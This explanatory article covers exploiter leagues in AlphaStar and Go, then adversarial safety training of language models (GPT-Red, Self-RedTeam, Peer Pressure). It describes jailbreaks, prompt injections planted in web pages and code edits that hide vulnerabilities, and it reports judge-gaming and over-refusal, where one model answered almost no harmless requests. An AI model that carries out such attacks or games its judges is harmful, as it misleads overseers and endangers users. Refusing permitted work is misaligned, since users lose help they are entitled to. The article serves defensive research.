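In a cannon rush, a Protoss player secretly builds a Pylon near the opponent's base to power gun towers called Photon Cannons. Liu describes one game in which AlphaStar, also playing Protoss, lost to a variant of this attack. The human player placed two Pylons in a narrow space and built a cannon between them. AlphaStar sent workers to destroy the buildings, but they split up between the Pylons and the unfinished cannon and failed to stop it. Once the cannon was working, AlphaStar lost its advantage.

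AlphaStar had encountered cannon rushes before. They appear in human play, and one of the 17 validation agents used one. DeepMind also reported that agents in the January league favoured them early on and later abandoned them. Liu believes that AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual version. Huang and colleagues also cite the ladder replays as evidence that the attack worked against AlphaStar, but neither paper reports how many games it lost to the attack.

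The other losses Liu describes have little in common with a cannon rush. One player repeatedly teleported Battlecruisers, large Terran warships, into AlphaStar's base to kill its workers. In another game, AlphaStar had an army and workforce of 135 against its opponent's 38, but the two sides were destroying each other's bases. AlphaStar lost all its buildings first, and a player with no buildings loses the game.

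At least five causes could leave such gaps, and several of them may contribute to the same loss.

### Search: some counters are too long to find by chance

An exploiter earns a reward for an attack only after carrying it out well enough to win. Suppose an attack takes 20 correct choices in a row, and the exploiter makes each one with the same probability. The chance of completing the attack in one game is then:

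| chance of each correct choice | chance of all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 8 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |

AlphaStar's agents made a decision about every 370 milliseconds, or around 1,600 times in a ten-minute game. A main exploiter's limit of 4 billion steps therefore allows at most about 2.5 million games of that length. If an attack requires 20 correct choices and the exploiter has a 50% chance of making each one, it would complete the attack two or three times before its reset. It would probably lose even those games because it had little practice with the units. A real attack can require far more than 20 choices, as in Vinyals and colleagues' example of learning to win with aircraft.

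Huang and colleagues' build-order experiment is the best evidence that exploiters miss strategies in practice. Their exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never completed any of six neglected build orders, even though that reward encouraged them to follow those build orders, which a reward only for winning would not do.

An exploiter that starts from an imitation of human play finds familiar attacks much more easily, because it already makes most of the right choices. This start helps less with attacks that people rarely use, and the penalty for moving away from the imitation policy discourages them further. Liu argues that this penalty, together with the main agents' reward for copying human strategies, kept AlphaStar from exploring. In the published games, the Protoss agent opened in almost the same way every time, and the Zerg agent used one plan in 93% of its games.

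This is only suggestive, because the repetitive games came from main agents, whereas Vinyals and colleagues found that exploiters quickly tried many combinations of units. Nobody has trained a full league with and without the penalty and compared the weaknesses its exploiters found. Removing all human data made AlphaStar far weaker, so the data probably helped the search more than it restricted it.

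Agents may also learn too little strategy because there are easier ways to improve. Vinyals and colleagues found that letting AlphaStar act faster made it weaker, possibly because it refined its control of units at the expense of learning different strategies.

However, the difficulty of finding attacks doesn't explain the cannon-rush losses well. The attack is short and familiar, and agents in the January league had found it early. A difficult search better explains why agents never find some attacks than why they defend poorly against known ones.

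### Coverage: how large a population has to be

A league can also have too few players to represent all the strategies that beat one another in cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) works out how many players are enough in an idealised game.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" describes the strategies of a game as forming a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are many ways to play moderately well, but few ways to play perfectly or lose to everyone.

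In the simplest version of the model, the strategies form separate layers $L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_k$, with the strongest first. Every strategy in a stronger layer beats every strategy in a weaker one, so a circle of strategies that each beat the next can only occur within a single layer. The layers get larger from $L_1$ down to $L_z$ and then get smaller.

Training keeps a population $P$ of fixed size. At each step, it finds a new strategy that beats every current member, and this replaces an old one. If the strongest member is in layer $L_i$, at or above the widest layer, training is certain to reach the top when

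$$|P| \geq |L_i| .$$

If every member is below the widest layer, the population has to be at least as large as $L_z$.

A new strategy has to beat the strongest member of the population, so it can't come from a weaker layer. If it comes from the same layer, it must be new to the population, because a strategy only ties with itself. Once the population contains the whole layer, the next strategy can only come from a stronger one. Layers above the widest one get smaller, so a population large enough to contain one of them can also contain any stronger layer.

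The earlier variation on rock-paper-scissors, with a fourth strategy that beats the other three, has two layers: the fourth strategy on top, and rock, paper and scissors below it. With a population of one, training can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. The theorem guarantees that a population of three escapes this cycle, but two are enough here because only the fourth strategy beats both rock and paper.

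The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The game has two players, a finite number of strategies and no randomness, and one side's gain is the other's loss.
- The layers are perfectly separate.
- Training can always find a strategy that beats the whole population, if one exists.

The last assumption guarantees that the learner's search succeeds. If the learner can't find the fourth strategy, a population of three strategies gets stuck, however well it covers its layer. The theorem also describes where training ends up, so an agent taken from the league before it reaches the top can still lose to every strategy in the layers above.

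Most games don't have such layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also prove a version of the result for *Nash clusters*. The first cluster contains every strategy that has some weight in the equilibrium of the whole game. Removing these strategies and solving the remaining game gives the second cluster, and so on. If a population contains a complete cluster, any strategy that beats all its members must come from a stronger cluster.

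The clusters could be very large. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that games in which players can exchange $n$ bits of information before the result is settled contain circles of at least $2^n$ strategies, rounded down. In their construction, each player uses its first moves to identify itself, and the two then play out a result fixed in advance for that pair. This method shows that Go has a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. For StarCraft games limited to ten minutes, $n$ is at least 36,000.

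AlphaStar's league of about 900 players was not necessarily too small. Most strategies in these giant circles are weak and strange, and imitation learning starts a league well above most of them, so the league only has to cover the circles at its own level. Nobody knows how many strategies that takes, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to find out without working through the whole game.

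Researchers tested how population size affects training on small board games and other simple games, using about 1,000 sample strategies for each. Training started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but above a certain size, training reached the best strategies in almost every real game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that populations of 50 or more also reached the best strategies, because the Nash clusters in its data were never much larger than 50. Both results depend on which strategies the researchers sampled, since a sample without a cannon rush would not include the players needed to cover it.

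The evidence that AlphaStar's league was too small is weak. Its main agents showed few signs of cycling through the same strategies, and the equilibrium over the league's players kept shifting towards newer ones. But those measurements covered only strategies already in the league.

### Timing: unfinished attacks disappear

An exploiter may run out of time before it finishes learning a successful attack. At AlphaStar's stated speed, a main exploiter reached its 4-billion-step limit after about 22 hours and then lost everything it had learned. An attack that takes 30 hours to learn would not be found even if the exploiter ran for the whole 44 days, because each attempt would start from the same place and stop after about 22 hours.

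League exploiters get more time because they have only a 25% chance of being reset after each copy. Each copy takes about 11 hours if they run to the limit, so an exploiter that needs 30 hours to learn an attack must avoid a reset twice, which has a probability of $0.75^2$, or 56%. However, league exploiters train against all the frozen players, so they may not spend that time on the main agent's weakness.

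The league keeps a frozen copy of the unfinished attack, but the main agent may rarely practise against it. If the main agent wins 95% of games against the copy, prioritized fictitious self-play with $p=2$ gives the copy a weight of only 0.0025. A person who later completes the attack will then face an agent with almost no practice against it.

The main agent also changes while the exploiter is learning. During a main exploiter's 22-hour attempt, the main agent keeps training and adds two copies of itself to the league. It may stop making the mistake that the exploiter was beginning to exploit, either because it has learned to avoid it or because it has switched to a strategy in which the mistake doesn't come up. If it has only switched strategies, the weakness may return after the exploiter has moved on.

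Han and colleagues' experience with TStarBot-X fits this explanation. Their newly reset exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent. A league that let exploiters continue from promising older copies did better, but it also used different starting policies. In *FightLadder*, new exploiters beat finished league agents when the targets were frozen and the exploiters were never reset, but those agents had other weaknesses too. No experiment has changed only the resets or only the movement of the target and counted the weaknesses found, so the evidence that timing is a separate cause is circumstantial.

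Resetting exploiters and updating their targets are also useful. Without resets, an exploiter may spend the whole run improving one attack. If the target stays frozen for too long, the exploiter may learn to exploit a mistake that the main agent has already corrected.

### Perception: a defence is useless if the agent doesn't see the attack coming

In StarCraft, an agent can know how to stop an attack and still lose because it notices the attack too late. Scouting would give it more time, but scouting takes units away from other tasks, and training may remove the habit if surprise attacks become rare in the league.

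For example, suppose an agent that never scouts wins 60% of games against ordinary opponents and 10% against opponents who rush. Scouting takes a worker away from gathering resources, which lowers its win rate against ordinary opponents to 58%, but it then wins 78% against rushers. The better choice depends on how many of its opponents rush:

| share of opponents who rush | average win rate without scouting | average win rate with scouting |
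|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 5% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| 2% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

The agent does better on average without scouting when fewer than about 3% of its opponents rush. But if it doesn't scout, an opponent who rushes every game beats it 90% of the time.

Prioritized fictitious self-play matches the agent more often with opponents that beat it, so it should correct this only if the old rushers in the league are still dangerous. If they control their units badly, the agent can beat them even without warning, and a more skilful human rusher can still surprise it.

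The replays show that AlphaStar scouted too little. Liu reports that the Zerg agent never scouted with workers, only with slow-flying Overlords, and lost some games to rushes as a result. The Terran agent scouted mostly against other Terran players. The Protoss agent scouted most often, but not in every game.

AlphaStar sometimes failed to react even when it had enough information. In one game, invisible Lurkers attacked its army repeatedly for several minutes. It could have built a unit that reveals them, but never did. Human players routinely build such units, so its training data probably contained many examples.

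The strongest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' tests of ROA-Star's opponent-modelling network and scouting reward. They compared agents with and without these additions against opponents that each followed one strategy:

| opponent's strategy | re-run of AlphaStar | with opponent modelling and scouting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Void Rays (aircraft) | 54% | 60% |
| hidden Dark Shrine (invisible Dark Templar) | 50% | 56% |
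| teleporting Stalkers | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors (explosive ground units) | 48% | 58% |

The improved agent also changed its first important building more often to suit the opponent. In a separate set of 2,000 games, it discovered new enemy buildings much sooner. A developer can measure this in any game with hidden information by recording how long an agent takes to see something it should respond to.

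Huang and colleagues also examined the memory of the re-run's network while it played four different opponents. They saw no clear difference in the memory between opponents, even while the opponents were building different units. The new network's estimates did differ between opponents by the sixth minute.

The experiment tested the extra network and the scouting reward together, so it can't show that scouting alone produced the gains. Huang and colleagues also link AlphaStar's cannon-rush losses to its lack of scouting, but in the game Liu describes, AlphaStar found the cannon before it was finished and still defended badly. Earlier scouting would have given its workers more time, but AlphaStar might still not have learned which building to attack. ROA-Star, which had both additions, stopped a professional's cannon rush, although two of the three professionals who played 20 games against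 it still finished even with it.

### Narrow repair: learning to stop one version of an attack

An agent can learn to defend against the exact attack it trained on and still lose to a slight variation. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where neither player has hidden information.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an exploiter that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The exploiter gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo fails to recognise the danger in time. The exploiter loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One of the researchers learned to carry out this *cyclic attack* without a computer.

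KataGo's developer, David Wu, began fixing the weakness in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attack, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The updated program never lost to the original exploiter. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then continued training exploiters against frozen copies of the updated versions.

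They also tried a stronger defence that resembles a small league with one main agent and one main exploiter. It had nine rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter in 18% of its games, and by self-play in the rest.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the exploiter until it wins most of its games or reaches its computing limit.

As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer and trained the new program by self-play, in case the original network design was causing the weakness.

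KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. With 64 visits a move, the usual kind of network is already superhuman, while the vision transformer needs about 32,768 to reach the level of top human players. The exploiters had these results:

| defence | exploiter | visits per move | exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
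| hand-written positions, December 2023 | retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| hand-written positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| hand-written positions, May 2024 | retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds | exploiter from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| nine rounds | newly trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| nine rounds | the same | 4,096 | 4% |
| vision transformer | retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

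The gift attack was the only new kind of attack. In it, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to take one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. All the other successful exploiters used cyclic attacks that differed in details like the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular shapes without learning the general fact that a ring can be captured.

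The newly trained exploiter started from an early copy that did not yet use the cyclic attack, and it had no access to the versions of KataGo from the intermediate rounds. It still found a cyclic attack, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target.

Forgetting can't explain the result, because after each round KataGo could still beat the exploiters from all earlier rounds. A moving target or resets can't explain it either, because each exploiter trained against a frozen opponent and continued from the previous round's parameters. Three of the exploiters did rather badly against their own targets, and Tseng and colleagues think these exploiters got stuck. A league resets its exploiters partly to avoid this.

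The defences made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the newly trained exploiter won only 4% of games against the version from the nine rounds, and extra training did not help it much. The exploiter from the ninth round, however, won 42% even when KataGo searched 16 times as much. A developer who ran only the first test might have considered the program nearly safe.

The nine rounds used a single line of exploiters descended from the original cyclic attack and had no league exploiters, so these experiments don't show that AlphaStar's full league would have failed in Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or other ways of training against many strategies might work better, but they did not test them.

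AlphaStar's loss to two Pylons and a cannon looks like the same problem, if Liu is right that AlphaStar could stop the ordinary cannon rush. But the agent might just have defended badly in that one game. A tester could check by starting many games from that position, moving the Pylons slightly each time, and seeing whether AlphaStar's defence fails only for certain layouts.

### What more computing power would change

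More training would help with some of these causes much more than others:

| cause | effect of more computing power | strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| search | small for long attacks | good for neglected build orders, weaker for the effect of human data |
| coverage | helps if the new players are different | proof for idealised games, experiments in small ones |
| timing | helps if exploiters get the extra time | no direct test |
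| perception | probably small without a change in training | direct test, but of two changes together |
| narrow repair | partial | strong in Go, one suggestive game in StarCraft |

If an exploiter has a 50% chance of getting each choice in an attack right, every extra choice the attack requires halves the chance of completing it. Doubling the number of games makes up for only one extra choice. Raising the chance per choice from 50% to 70% makes completing a 20-choice attack over 800 times as likely, so a better starting policy or a more helpful reward can help far more than a longer run.

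Timing is the easiest problem to address with extra computing power, as long as that power goes to the exploiters. They could train for longer before a reset, or the league could pause the main agent while they catch up. If every agent trains twice as fast under the same step limits, an exploiter is still reset after the same number of steps and loses its progress.

A larger league improves coverage only if its new players use different strategies. Huang and colleagues improved their agents' perception on the same hardware by changing the network and the reward. Running the old league for longer would not by itself make scouting worthwhile if surprise attacks stayed rare.

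The Go results are mixed. The December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo had more than twice as much training on the hand-written positions as the May 2023 version, and retrained exploiters still beat them in more than half of games. But learning to resist any one exploiter took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to train varied exploiters, so that the program can practise against many more attacks with the same computing power.

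## Attacker populations in the safety training of language models

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also use exploiters to find and fix weaknesses. An attacker model is rewarded for writing text that makes a defender model misbehave. The defender trains on these attacks and is rewarded for resisting them. The attacker corresponds to AlphaStar's main exploiters, and the defender corresponds to the main agent, which the developers keep.

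There are two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker tries to get help that the developers have trained the model to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker tries to make the model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user, for example by placing these instructions in a web page that the model reads during a task.

Developers can also train a model on a fixed collection of attacks, but Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red* that the model quickly learns the patterns in the collection and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt. KataGo's defences against the cyclic attack had the same problem.

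### Judges and refusals

The rules of StarCraft determine who has won, but in safety training a judge model usually decides whether the defender's answer was harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect the reward. An attacker can earn points by eliciting harmless answers that the judge labels harmful, and a defender can earn points by giving harmful answers that the judge labels harmless.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran into this problem when they trained attackers against fixed targets in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. When they rewarded an attacker for triggering a single automatic detector, it more often learned to satisfy the detector without achieving the real goal. They saw little of this after they switched to a judge model with written criteria for many different goals.

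Changing the goals and the judge together lowered the measured success considerably. On goals used in training, as scored by a judge model, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On new goals, as scored by detectors, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% before training. For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero because the attacker's instructions had drifted from the original goal, so it was attempting something the detector didn't check for. A developer who saw only the zero might have concluded that the target was robust.

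Unlike a StarCraft player, a language model can also defend itself easily by refusing every request. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing safety method that almost eliminated harmful answers. However, the model went from answering 92% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests to answering 0.4%. Safety training therefore has to include harmless requests and penalise the defender for refusing them (*over-refusal*).

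Rewarding the defender for usefulness can make the game non-zero-sum, because neither side succeeds when the defender resists an attack but fails to finish its user's task. Exploitability also becomes an incomplete measure, since a model that refuses everything would look impossible to exploit. A test of a defender should measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the defender answers harmless requests.

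### GPT-Red: one attacker and many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, is an attacker that specialises in prompt injections. It started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Each training game has five steps:

1. The system chooses a defender, a task for it, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining simulated private data.
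2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not control. These earn nothing.
4. The defender encounters the final attack during its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the task.
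5. Both models learn from the result.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared this method with training against frozen attackers. One frozen attacker wrote its attacks without testing them, and another could test and revise them. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust on held-out tests when its attacker was also learning. Training the attacker takes extra computing power, so this experiment alone doesn't show which method gives the most robustness for a given amount of computing power.

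Later versions of the attacker were also better at beating almost all versions of the defender, old and new, which suggests that the attacker was not forgetting. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack.

However, training with a single learning defender often narrowed the attacks too. The team therefore used many defenders that resisted different attacks, so that the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. To check this, they trained an early version against nine frozen defenders. When an attack worked on one defender, they tried it on the other eight. It did not always work on them, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. AlphaStar's league got its variety from several exploiters and repeated resets, whereas GPT-Red is a single attacker that gets it from a varied set of targets.

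OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways:

| test of GPT-5.6 | result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, after training on the weaker half | resisted more than half |
| kinds of task left out of the attack training, including all agentic coding | resisted more than half |
| new attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | fewer than 4% succeeded |
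| attacks written by people for that competition | none succeeded |

The best result in the first two rows was 89%. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts at one type of attack that GPT-Red had discovered. GPT-5.1, which had trained without attacks from a strong automated attacker, resisted 5.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement.

The tests with new tasks are good evidence that the defence carries over to unfamiliar situations, but weaker evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar attackers. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, but it had supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. The competition attacks came from people, but were fixed texts written before GPT-5.6 existed. A new exploiter trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test than either.

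### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, trying to disguise harmful requests and make harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. In each role, the model can reason before it writes, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role.

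A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gains or loses points for the harmfulness of its answer, and again for refusing or answering appropriately. If both parts are worth 1 point, its score is:

| | refuses | gives a harmless answer | gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful request | +2 | 0 | −2 |
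| harmless request | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite of the defender's score. If half of the requests are harmless, a defender that always refuses averages 1 point, while one that refuses only harmful requests and answers the others safely averages 2. Without the second part of the score, both would average 1, and the defender would not be rewarded for being useful.

Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. In that version, an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender and a safe one scores at least 0. The proof has three steps:

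1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1.
2. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1.
3. A defender that always refuses would score at least 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching to this policy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

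The theorem needs the judge to be right about every answer, since "safe" here means whatever the judge scores as safe. It also assumes the attacker can send any prompt, and it doesn't guarantee training will reach an equilibrium. If the attacker never finds a prompt, the defender gets no training in answering it safely, as with the missed strategy in PSRO.

The actual training also rewards the players for using the right format, and the attacker for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on which policies the players can use, and argue that the theorem still holds within those limits. But one of their example limits, that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, rules out the always-refusing defender in step 3. The proof then needs another policy for the defender to switch to, such as refusing every harmful request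 and answering every harmless one safely. Such a policy may be far harder for a real model to learn than refusing everything.

Self-RedTeam made models safer, but many attacks still worked. For the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of disguised harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% for a similar model trained on fixed attacks. The model still answered 96% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious. However, an attack program that plans over several messages succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

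To check whether the defender had learned only to score well with its judge, the team trained a smaller model with a different judge and scored it with the original one, among other tests. The smaller model did better than the first version on 8 of 11 safety measures, so the gains are less likely to have come from one judge's mistakes, though two judges can make the same mistakes.

### Whether joint training narrows the attacks

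Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam's attacks with those of an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied by a measure of differences in meaning. When another model sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, one tactic accounted for 86% of the attacks from the attacker trained alone, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. A natural explanation is that a fixed defender never learns to stop a tactic that works, so training doesn't push the attacker to try others.

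However, a learning defender was not enough by itself to make the attacks varied. When the team removed the private reasoning step, self-play produced less varied attacks than any other setup, including training the attacker alone.

Two later studies found that attacks became narrower. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained separate attackers and defenders using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes several attacks for the same request, and each is credited by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The attacks that work most reliably become more common, and the attacker gets no reward for finding a second kind of attack.

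They report that this training tends to reduce the attacks to a few types. But their controlled study of variety used attackers trained alone against a fixed GPT-4.1. After 200 training steps, nearly all the sampled attacks used the same general framing. Of two techniques for keeping the attacker's word choices more random, one slightly increased variety, mostly in surface details, but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%, and the other changed almost nothing. These results agree with Liu and colleagues' result for an attacker trained alone, but give little evidence about the effect of a learning defender.

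Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, did measure variety during joint training. In each round of this November 2026 reproduction, the attacker trained twice with GRPO and the defender then trained once by a different method. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. A separate network turned each attack into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) such that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks for request $b$ after $u$ training updates, the attack diversity retention is

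$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)} .$$

A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread. Tava ran the experiment three times for 12 rounds:

| | run 1 | run 2 | run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
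| first attacks that succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| first attacks that succeeded, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

(The success rates are against the original, untrained defender.)

The attacker became far more successful while losing almost 40% of its variety. Part of the loss may come from the attacks getting longer, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR after round 12 was between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also chose when to stop after seeing variety fall below the 0.75 threshold, which may make the final figures look slightly too clear-cut.

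A developer who stopped after four rounds would have seen little sign of the problem, and in run 1 the attacks had become more varied by then. ADR can also hide differences between runs. Runs 1 and 3 ended with almost the same ADR, but the most common type of attack made up 79% of successes in run 1 and only 32% in run 3.

The studies do not measure the same kind of variety:

| study | attacks compared | compared with |
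|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | attacks for many different requests | an attacker trained alone |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | eight attacks for the same request | attackers with other randomness settings |
| Tava | eight attacks for the same request | the same attacker before training |

Their conclusions can therefore all be true. Suppose an attacker's variety falls from 1.0 to 0.6 during joint training, but would have fallen to 0.4 if the attacker had trained alone. The attacks have become narrower, but joint training has preserved more variety than training alone would have. Tava did not train an attacker against a frozen defender for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether joint training caused the loss or limited it.

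Liu and colleagues, however, report that variety stayed high throughout self-play. Their attacker reasoned before writing and earned rewards for drawing out both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, whereas Tava's attacker earned rewards only for successful attacks involving harmful requests. Either difference could explain the disagreement, as could the different learning algorithms.

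OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red fits both sets of results. Attacks became less varied when the defender was fixed, and often when there was a single learning defender, but Wallace and colleagues do not report measurements of variety for those comparisons.

Embeddings and lists of tactics measure how attacks look, much as behavioural diversity does in games, so they don't show how many different weaknesses the attacks exploit. OpenAI's test of whether attacks also work against other defenders is closer to response diversity, because it compares what the attacks achieve.

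### Peer Pressure: populations on both sides

In *Peer Pressure* (October 2026), Pahwa, Ge and colleagues trained four attackers and four defenders together at Amazon Web Services. Each attacker edits a real program to complete a programming task while hiding a security weakness, and the defenders review the edit. In some games, the attacker must instead make a harmless edit and earns reward if the defenders flag it. These games discourage defenders from flagging everything, just as harmless requests discourage a chatbot from refusing everything.

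The system runs the program to check whether an edit is vulnerable. An edit earns nothing unless the program builds, passes its tests and completes the task. If the edit is supposed to contain a weakness, a prepared exploit must also work against it. The researchers compared this check with a tool that only analyses the code. Among 600 edits, the tool flagged 18% of those that no exploit could trigger and missed 5% of those that an exploit could. If the tool's results had determined the reward, attackers could have earned it for weaknesses that did not exist.

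The eight players are small sets of extra parameters added to the same frozen language model, so the population needs fewer computing resources than eight full models. Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the weakest player on each side with a modified copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. It judges weakness partly by how much each player's strategies differ from the others'.

The method also changes how players earn credit. Two attackers receive the same task and face the same defenders, and each one's credit is its reward minus the other's. If they score 0.9 and 0.7 on an easy task, their credits are +0.2 and −0.2, the same as if they score 0.3 and 0.1 on a hard task. If credit were instead the reward minus the overall average of 0.5, both attackers would get positive credit on the easy task and negative credit on the hard one. Defenders earn credit in the same way as attackers.

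The population beat a single attacker and defender trained with the same budget. The researchers tested one defender from each method on four programs not used in training, where random guessing would score 50%. They also used the population method to train a guard against jailbreaks, with a classifier as judge.

| training | accuracy on unseen programs | successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| fixed examples only | 59.3% | 9.2% |
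| one attacker and one defender | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| populations, ordinary credit | 62.5% | 5.9% |
| populations, credit relative to peers | 64.8% | 4.6% |

In the code test, using a population added only 1.1 points of the 3.4-point gain over a single pair, and the new way of giving credit added the other 2.3. Four defenders trained without co-evolving attackers reached 62.2%, almost the same as the population with ordinary credit. In the jailbreak test, the population accounted for more of the gain, 2.3 of 3.6 points. The guards all refused between 3.5% and 3.9% of harmless requests, so the better ones did not score higher by refusing more.

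Variety within the population also mattered. When Pahwa and colleagues stopped replacing weak players and stopped rewarding players for being different, accuracy on unseen programs fell by 1.2 points and the players used a narrower range of strategies.

The attackers' success rate rose from 19% to 37% against the original defenders, but stayed around 14% against the defenders they were training with, which had also been improving.

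Running the code makes wins much more trustworthy, but it limits what the attackers can discover. They are given a location in the program and a known type of weakness that the researchers have already shown to be exploitable there, and they learn only how to hide that weakness. They would get no reward for a new type of weakness, because the system has no prepared exploit to confirm it.

False alarms would also be a problem in everyday use. On the program used in training, the defender caught 84% of vulnerable edits and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 edits were vulnerable, it would catch 84 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.
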